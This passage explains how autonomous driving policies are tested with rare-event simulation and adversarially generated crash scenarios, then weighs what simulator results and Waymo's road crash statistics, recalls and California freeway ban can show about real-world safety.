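In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) applied this method to a two-kilometre stretch of Californian highway with five other vehicles. They trained several models of human drivers on the NGSIM recordings with MGAIL. They used the differences between these models to build a probability distribution over driver models, from which they could draw new drivers that varied in similar ways. They also varied the starting positions and speeds.

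They used the cross-entropy method to find a useful *q*. It runs a batch of simulations, picks the most dangerous ones (the worst 1 per cent, for example), shifts the distribution towards them and repeats. The resulting traffic tended to box in the ego vehicle, and the cars behind it drove 20 per cent faster than before.

The event they measured was a very short time to collision, which is not always followed by a crash. The table gives the estimated frequency of this event per million runs, with standard errors, for a policy that used laser scans.

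| Method | Below 0.14 seconds | Below 0.19 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1,300,000 ordinary runs | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 1,330 ± 32 |
| 100,000 ordinary runs | 20.0 ± 14.1 | 1,320 ± 115 |
| 100,000 weighted runs | 19.8 ± 8.9 | 1,080 ± 95 |

Weighting helped more with the rarer event. For the more common event, the weighted estimate was about 2.5 standard errors below the best ordinary estimate. The gap may be due to chance, or the altered traffic may have left out some of the milder conflicts, as with the attentive drivers in the example.

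The comparison also leaves out the 500,000 runs used to find *q* (100 rounds of 5,000). If the researchers had used all 600,000 runs for ordinary simulation, the standard error for the rarer event would have been about 5.8, which is smaller than the 8.9 they got with weighting. The method did give a more precise estimate for a second policy, which drove from camera images. Finding *q* took only 20,000 runs, and 50,000 weighted runs then gave an estimate of 59 ± 18 per million for times below 0.22 seconds. With 70,000 ordinary runs, the standard error would have been about 39.

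Across their experiments, O'Kelly and colleagues found 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary simulation. However, the weights recover the rate of these events only for traffic that behaves like the MGAIL models, so if those models drive carelessly too often or too rarely, the estimate will be wrong too.

### Searching near real crashes

Another way to find failures quickly is to start from crashes that have happened. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (Zhou, 2025) used records of 143 crashes between passenger cars in China to build a rear-end scenario, in which the ego vehicle follows a car that slows down. The scenario varies the speeds of the two cars, the gap between them and the deceleration of the car in front. Dividing the range of each variable into steps gave 60,480 combinations.

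The algorithm changes one of the four numbers to reach a nearby combination it has not yet tested, then runs the simulation. If the new combination is more dangerous, the search continues from there. It sometimes also continues from a less dangerous one, so that it doesn't get stuck around a single group of crashes.

Zhou tested Apollo, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. In 11,000 tests, 23.02 per cent of the combinations tried by the adaptive search ended in a crash, compared with 4.37 per cent under random testing. Zhou also reports that the search found 96.83 per cent of the crashes found by any of the four methods compared. As an independent check, the crash rate under random testing implies about 2,640 crashes among all the combinations. The adaptive search found about 2,530, which is nearly all of them.

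Neither percentage is a natural crash rate, because even random testing treats every combination as equally likely and the ranges come from crashes. Zhou also did not separate avoidable crashes from unavoidable ones. In the hardest combination, the ego vehicle is travelling at 16.5 m/s, 13.5 metres behind a car that is travelling at 5.5 m/s and slowing at 1.85 m/s². The ego vehicle would have to brake at 6.3 m/s² immediately to avoid a crash. After a half-second delay, it would need to brake at about 11 m/s², which is more than most cars can manage.

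### Turning a safe scene into a dangerous one

Most recorded scenes end safely, often because somebody waited or kept a distance. Jing, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CounterScene*, look for the road user whose behaviour prevented a collision and change it. For two vehicles whose paths cross, they calculate

danger score = relative speed / (difference in arrival time + 0.5)

with speed in metres per second and time in seconds. A car with a relative speed of 8 m/s that reaches the crossing point 1.5 seconds after the ego vehicle scores 4. One with a relative speed of 10 m/s that arrives 4.5 seconds later scores 2, so the method would choose the first car.

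A diffusion model then generates new paths for every road user in the scene by refining random noise step by step. As it does, the method steers the chosen car towards the crossing point and reduces the difference in arrival time. A two-second difference falls to one second halfway through and to 0.2 seconds 90 per cent of the way through. The method doesn't steer the other road users, but the model lets them respond.

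In 100 scenes from nuScenes, CounterScene's collision rate over horizons of eight to ten seconds was 22.7 per cent. The rate was 12.3 per cent for CCDiff, which Jing and colleagues call the strongest alternative, and 15.3 per cent for STRIVE, an older method. CounterScene's paths also stayed closest to the recorded ones, with an average distance of 1.88 metres, compared with 2.09 for CCDiff and 2.72 for STRIVE.

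All the methods generated 16 versions of each scene and kept the most dangerous. If each version independently had a 1.6 per cent chance of a collision, this selection would produce a collision rate of 22.7 per cent. That rate is therefore useful for comparing generators, but it does not show how often such a change in behaviour would lead to a crash.

Choosing the right car affected realism more than the collision rate. When the researchers chose a car at random and kept the rest of the method the same, the collision rate fell only from 11 to 10 per cent, but the average distance from the recorded paths rose from 0.72 to 1.02 metres. They did not check whether the ego vehicle could have avoided the collisions.

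### Training an imitator on its own failures

Lu and colleagues' experiments with BC-SAC had already shown that training on difficult recorded segments reduces failures. Generated failures can be more dangerous than recorded ones, but the policy may learn too little from them. Do, Cao and colleagues (2026) warn in *SPHINX* that a search guided only by crashes can keep finding the same few kinds of failure or exploit flaws in the simulator. Two crashes may also have different causes, such as late recognition of a vehicle and unstable steering. Training on the generated scenes could then improve results there without correcting the underlying weakness.

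*KING* (Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea on an imitation policy in CARLA. The policy received an exact overhead map of the road and other vehicles, so perception errors could not cause its failures. KING starts with ordinary traffic and adjusts the steering and acceleration of the other vehicles to bring one of them closer to the ego vehicle. It penalizes adjustments that make these vehicles leave the road or hit one another. The simulation runs again after each adjustment, so the policy can react to the change.

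KING calculates the adjustments by passing gradients through a simple formula for vehicle motion, and saves time by ignoring how the policy would respond. With three minutes of computing per route, it found a collision in 82.5 per cent of scenes, compared with 75.8 per cent when the gradients also passed through the policy. Random search found one in 66.7 per cent, so the policy was easy to defeat even with a simple method.

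The researchers discarded about 20 per cent of the scenes because they were too hard for a rule-based expert with exact information about the other vehicles. This left about 300. They trained the policy further on recordings of the expert driving in 80 per cent of these, and kept the other scenes for testing. They also tested the policy on 82 short routes through busy junctions with hand-written traffic conflicts, in a town that KING had not used.

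| Further training on | Collisions, held-out KING scenes (%) | Collisions, busy junctions (%) | Route completed, busy junctions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100.00 | 17.48 | 93.86 |
| Ordinary driving | 57.14 | 19.51 | 95.66 |
| Found failures | 28.57 | 6.10 | 91.92 |
| Both | 28.57 | 8.13 | 94.42 |

The original policy's collision rate of 100 per cent is a misleading baseline, because the researchers had selected scenes in which it crashed. The other vehicles' movements are fixed once KING has finished, so a policy can avoid a collision just by arriving a little earlier or later. More training on ordinary driving alone cut the rate to 57.14 per cent. Adding the found failures to that training brought it down to 28.57 per cent, half the rate achieved with ordinary driving alone, which is the fairer baseline.

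A more direct solution is to make the test adapt to the policy. In *Scenario Orchestration for Closed-loop Policy Evaluation of Autonomous Driving*, Rong, Wang and colleagues (2026) change the speeds and routes of other vehicles during the run so that the intended conflict still happens. They record first whether it happened and only then whether the policy failed. With two rule-based drivers, one assertive and one conservative, their method produced the intended conflict in all 18 attempts, while a fixed script produced it in an average of 10. Hanselmann and colleagues did not check whether the intended conflict still happened, so some of the remaining improvement in the KING scenes may also come from a change in timing.

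Results at the busy junctions are better evidence, because KING did not create those conflicts. Training on both the found failures and ordinary driving cut the collision rate there from 17.48 to 8.13 per cent, or from about 14 routes to 7, and the policy completed slightly more of each route. Training on the failures alone reduced collisions further, but the policy completed less of each route, so mixing in ordinary driving helped to preserve progress.

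This improvement carried over to a new town and to conflicts from a different source, but those conflicts were still between vehicles at junctions, a kind KING also generates. Hanselmann and colleagues had also tested the original policy on longer routes with lighter traffic, but they left those routes out of the comparison after further training, so it would not show any loss of performance there.

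Another possible weakness is that the expert predicted the other vehicles' movements using information the policy lacked. The CARLA demonstrators that braked for hidden pedestrians had the same mismatch.

### Choosing scenes the policy can learn from

*From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy on dangerous scenes that are solvable but still difficult for it. The paper uses reinforcement learning, so its results are only indirect evidence about imitation learning.

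Their generator predicts 32 possible paths for one nearby vehicle. A rule-based expert, which is given that vehicle's future positions, drives through the scene once for each path. A path counts as solvable if the expert completes at least 85 per cent of its route without a collision. This test resembles Nishiyama and colleagues' test with a substitute driver, except that the expert has more information and starts at the beginning of the scene. Training the generator to prefer solvable paths raised the share of solvable scenes from 96.05 to 99.87 per cent. The average shortest time to collision stayed at about 0.58 seconds, so the scenes remained dangerous.

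A second network predicts the policy's chance of success in each scene. Its inputs include the policy's actions in 149 standard situations, which show how the policy currently drives. The training program then selects scenes in proportion to their predicted chance of failure. If the predicted chance of success is 30 per cent in one scene and 90 per cent in another, the policy trains on the first scene seven times as often as the second.

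The researchers used 382 recorded scenes for training and 98 others for testing, each nine seconds long. The table shows results averaged over several training runs.

| Training scenes | Crashes, ordinary scenes (%) | Crashes, adversarial scenes (%) | Route completed, ordinary scenes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded only | 18.65 | 40.31 | 73.69 |
| Unrestricted attacks | 15.95 | 35.77 | 75.73 |
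| Solvable attacks, chosen at random | 14.79 | 33.27 | 77.84 |
| Solvable attacks, matched to the policy | 11.80 | 31.37 | 79.30 |

Mei and colleagues report a crash rate of 11.80 per cent in ordinary scenes, compared with 15.95 per cent for a policy trained on unrestricted attacks, a relative reduction of 26 per cent. Compared with training on recorded scenes alone, the reduction is 37 per cent. In adversarial scenes, the relative reduction compared with unrestricted attacks was only 12 per cent.

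Most of the gain in ordinary scenes came from matching the scenes to the policy. Making the attacks solvable lowered the crash rate by 1.16 percentage points, which is less than the variation between training runs. This small effect is unsurprising, since only about 4 per cent of the attacks had been unsolvable. The full method needed 40.6 per cent fewer training steps to bring the crash rate below 16 per cent. That count excludes the preparation, which requires two previously trained expert policies and driving records from many earlier policies.

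In ordinary scenes, the policy crashed less and completed more of each route, but it still crashed in more than one in nine of them. The attacker was always a vehicle, as in KING, so neither study shows whether a policy trained this way would brake earlier for a pedestrian who steps into the road.

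## What simulator results can say about safety on the road

Training on dangerous scenes lowers a policy's crash rate in simulation, but passengers and pedestrians need to know its crash rate on the road. Discussions of driving policies often conflate three claims that each need separate evidence: that a policy drives like a human, that it passes a set of test scenarios, and that it causes less harm per mile than human drivers do.

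### Humanlike, tested and safe

A policy that drives like a human may still fail a safety test. Imitation objectives give little weight to rare dangers, so a policy can closely match ordinary human driving and still hit most of the pedestrians who step out late. Even a perfect copy of human drivers would fail some tests, because it would run red lights and miss hazards as often as they do.

Passing a set of scenarios doesn't establish a low rate of harm per mile either. Suppose a policy passes 999 of 1,000 scenarios and fails the one in which a child runs out between parked cars. Whether it is safer than a human driver depends on how often children run out on its routes, how fast the car hits them, and how many of those children human drivers would hit, none of which the pass rate measures.

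Individual passes and failures can mislead too. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, warn of false acceptance, where a test is too easy to distinguish safe policies from unsafe ones. If a traffic light stays green while the car drives through, reckless and careful policies both pass. The paper also describes false rejection, where a policy fails because the scenario demands more than the car's brakes can deliver.

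Their most serious objection is that engineers cannot assume a car that passes one test will pass similar ones. A car that stops for a pedestrian 12 metres ahead may not stop for one 15 metres ahead, because with the extra room the policy might steer it in front of her with too small a gap. Li and colleagues call an autopilot rational if passing a hard test implies passing easier ones. They call it determinate if completing a manoeuvre from one starting point implies completing it from every later point along the way. Most of the eight open autopilots they tested lacked these properties. Commercial systems may be more consistent, but engineers would have to demonstrate that before treating one pass as evidence about similar cases.

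### Three divided by the number of miles

Harm per mile is a rate, and simple statistics show how much driving it takes to measure a very low one. Suppose fatal crashes occur independently at a constant rate of λ per mile. The probability of none in *n* miles is e^(−λ*n*). The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

e^(−λ*n*) = 0.05, so λ = log 20 / *n* ≈ 3/*n*

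NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, estimates that 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025, or 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles (*Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025*, 2026). Setting 3/*n* equal to this rate shows that a fleet would have to drive about 273 million miles without a death to establish, with 95 per cent confidence, that its death rate is no higher than the national average.

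A fleet with half the national death rate would probably still fail this test. It would average 1.5 deaths per 273 million miles, with only a 22 per cent chance of none. The calculation also assumes that the software and driving conditions stay the same throughout, but developers often update their software.

Test sets of ten-second segments cover far fewer miles. Bronstein and colleagues' main test had 82,198 segments, or 228 hours of driving. At an average of 30 km/h, that is about 4,300 miles. A policy with no collisions in this test could still have a true rate of one collision every 1,400 miles. Covering 273 million miles would take about 5.3 billion segments, roughly 64,000 times as many.

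A simulator can cover the necessary distance. GIGAFLOW covers about a billion miles in one training run, and importance sampling can reduce the number of simulation runs needed. But the resulting bound applies only to simulated traffic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a real car meets an unusual construction closure once every 100,000 miles and drives into one in 20 of these closures. It would then drive into 500 closures in a billion miles. If the simulator contains no such closures, a billion simulated miles will reveal none of these failures.

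### Checking a simulator against the road

Engineers therefore need to show that a simulator predicts what happens on real streets. A convincing check would have four parts.

1. Before any driving, they fix one software version and use the simulator to forecast how often it will brake hard, touch another road user or injure someone on particular streets.
2. That version then drives on those streets, and the engineers count the same events using the same definitions.
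3. They compare the counts by type and severity. A simulator with too many rear-end collisions and too few collisions with pedestrians could get the total right by accident.
4. They also rerun real encounters in the simulator, to find out whether the simulated car acts as the real one did and whether simulated people respond to it as real people did.

Comparing a simulator's predictions with road data is slow for severe events because they are rare. Waymo's driverless cars now have about 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. Measuring such a rate to within 10 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, takes about 384 crashes, or 570 million miles. Measuring it to within 20 per cent takes about 140 million miles. Engineers can use hard braking and near misses instead, which are far more common, but they must then assume that a simulator that predicts near misses well also predicts injuries well.

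In a Waymo study of driving around Phoenix in 2019, Schwall and colleagues counted eight real or simulated collisions with airbag deployment in about 6.2 million miles, or 1.3 per million miles. For driverless operation in Phoenix up to June 2026, Waymo reports a rate of 0.30 per million miles. The simulations may have been too pessimistic, the software may have improved, or both, which is why forecasts need a fixed software version. The service area has also grown, and the two counts may define airbag crashes differently, so this comparison can't establish whether the simulator was accurate.

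Waymo describes its road record as a check, after deployment, on its process for approving software. As Waymo described it in 2020, that process combines simulation with closed-course tests, public-road tests and engineering judgement. A low crash rate on the road supports the process as a whole, but it is weaker evidence about the simulator, because the other tests may have caught problems the simulator missed.

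### Waymo's record on city streets

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American urban areas. Waymo compares their crashes with police records of human driving in the same areas. Its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes with an injury and 95 per cent fewer with a serious injury or death. The second figure is based on about three crashes, compared with the 58 expected at the human rate.

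The table gives the number of injury crashes of each type, whoever was at fault. The human column gives the number human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance.

| Type of crash | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
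| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary, after another crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's total, and in many of them the other driver probably made the mistake. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and finds that many involved serious errors by other drivers. A car that brakes unexpectedly can contribute to a rear-end crash without being legally at fault, so counting all rear-end crashes makes sense.

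The size of the reduction depends on how researchers estimate the human crash rate. Waymo raises the police count of injury crashes because an official study estimates that 32 per cent go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. Waymo also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but cannot adjust for the time of day. The benchmark covers all human drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones. Beating this average matters for public health, but it doesn't show that the cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver.

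An outside analysis reached a similar conclusion. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers read the crash reports and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer of these than human drivers and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. The overall reduction was only 35 per cent in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher than the human rate. The analysis is independent, but the mileage and the crash reports both came from Waymo. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because they don't publish their driverless mileage.

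Deaths are still too rare to draw conclusions from. Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* reports that three fatal collisions had involved Waymo's cars by late August 2026, and that none was considered the fault of the Waymo car. In two of them, human drivers ran into an empty Waymo from behind. In the third, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw him against a Waymo. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) places that collision in Dallas in August, so two of the three fall within the 271.3 million miles.

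With two fatal collisions, the 95 per cent upper bound rises from 3/*n* to about 6.3/*n*, or 2.3 per 100 million miles. The best estimate is 0.7. The true rate could therefore be well below the national figure of 1.10 or about twice that. The comparison is loose because the national figure counts deaths, not fatal collisions, and includes freeways and rural roads.

Counting only deaths that a Waymo car caused would bring the number of deaths back to zero and the bound to 1.1. But the human figure would then also have to exclude deaths that the driver in question did not cause, which would lower it. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths.

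### California's freeway bar

Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, because its cars have driven too few freeway miles. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. On 5 November, three of them had entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on a San Francisco freeway, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly driven into zones where people were working.

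Waymo says the construction incidents caused no collisions or injuries. It restricted freeway driving in its other markets while it reviewed the cars' performance. On 19 November it filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo had already completed the update for directed traffic but was still working on the one for closed lanes.

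The ban is consistent with the injury figures, which exclude the roads where the incidents took place. Even if those roads were included, a car that enters a closure without hitting anyone wouldn't raise the injury rate. The regulator acted on the danger to workers before anybody was hurt. Waiting for a statistically significant number of injuries would have meant letting workers get hurt in order to measure the risk.

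The incidents also show that a known failure can return after a correction. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo had recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June, after its software failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones in April and May. The department says that the November incidents came after Waymo had made corrections. Similarly, Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 because they had passed stopped school buses, and federal investigators are now examining why most of the violations came after the company said it had deployed the fix.

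Li and colleagues describe the risk that a correction works in every scene engineers use to check it but fails in a slightly different one. Training on simulated failures, as KING does, carries the same risk, so developers need to test the trained system on new forms of the same hazard, such as a closure marked by a parked truck instead of cones.

### What the record can say about imitation

Waymo's crash figures measure a complete system. Its 2020 safety account lists lidar, radar, cameras and microphones, backup steering and braking, and staff who can assist the car remotely. Any of these could account for much of a low crash rate. Likewise, a car that enters a closed lane may have failed to detect the cones, relied on an outdated map or made a bad plan from correct information.

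The developers also don't specify how much of the credit belongs to imitation. Waymo's researchers have trained planners by imitation, but Bronstein and colleagues tested theirs only in simulation. *Waymo Safety Methodology*, an outside summary, describes a design announced in December 2025 that uses one foundation model, a large general-purpose network, as the basis for the driver, the simulator and a "critic". Such a network could learn from recordings, rewards or both. Sharing it between the driver and the simulator could also repeat the problem of testing an imitator among imitators.

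Other developers combine learning methods and rules differently. The version of DriveRL on Xiaomi's small fleet learned from rewards and self-play, while Gao and colleagues' adaptation of openpilot combined imitation with a hand-written braking rule.

We therefore can't conclude from Waymo's good record on city streets that imitation alone is safe, or blame imitation for the company's freeway failures. The published totals also combine every software release, so they wouldn't show the effect of a change in training method. To isolate that effect, a company would have to drive the same streets with two versions of its software that differ only in how the planner was trained. This would be slow because injury crashes are now so rare. Even if one version had twice the injury rate of the other, the company would have only about an even chance of detecting the difference after 20 million miles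 with each.
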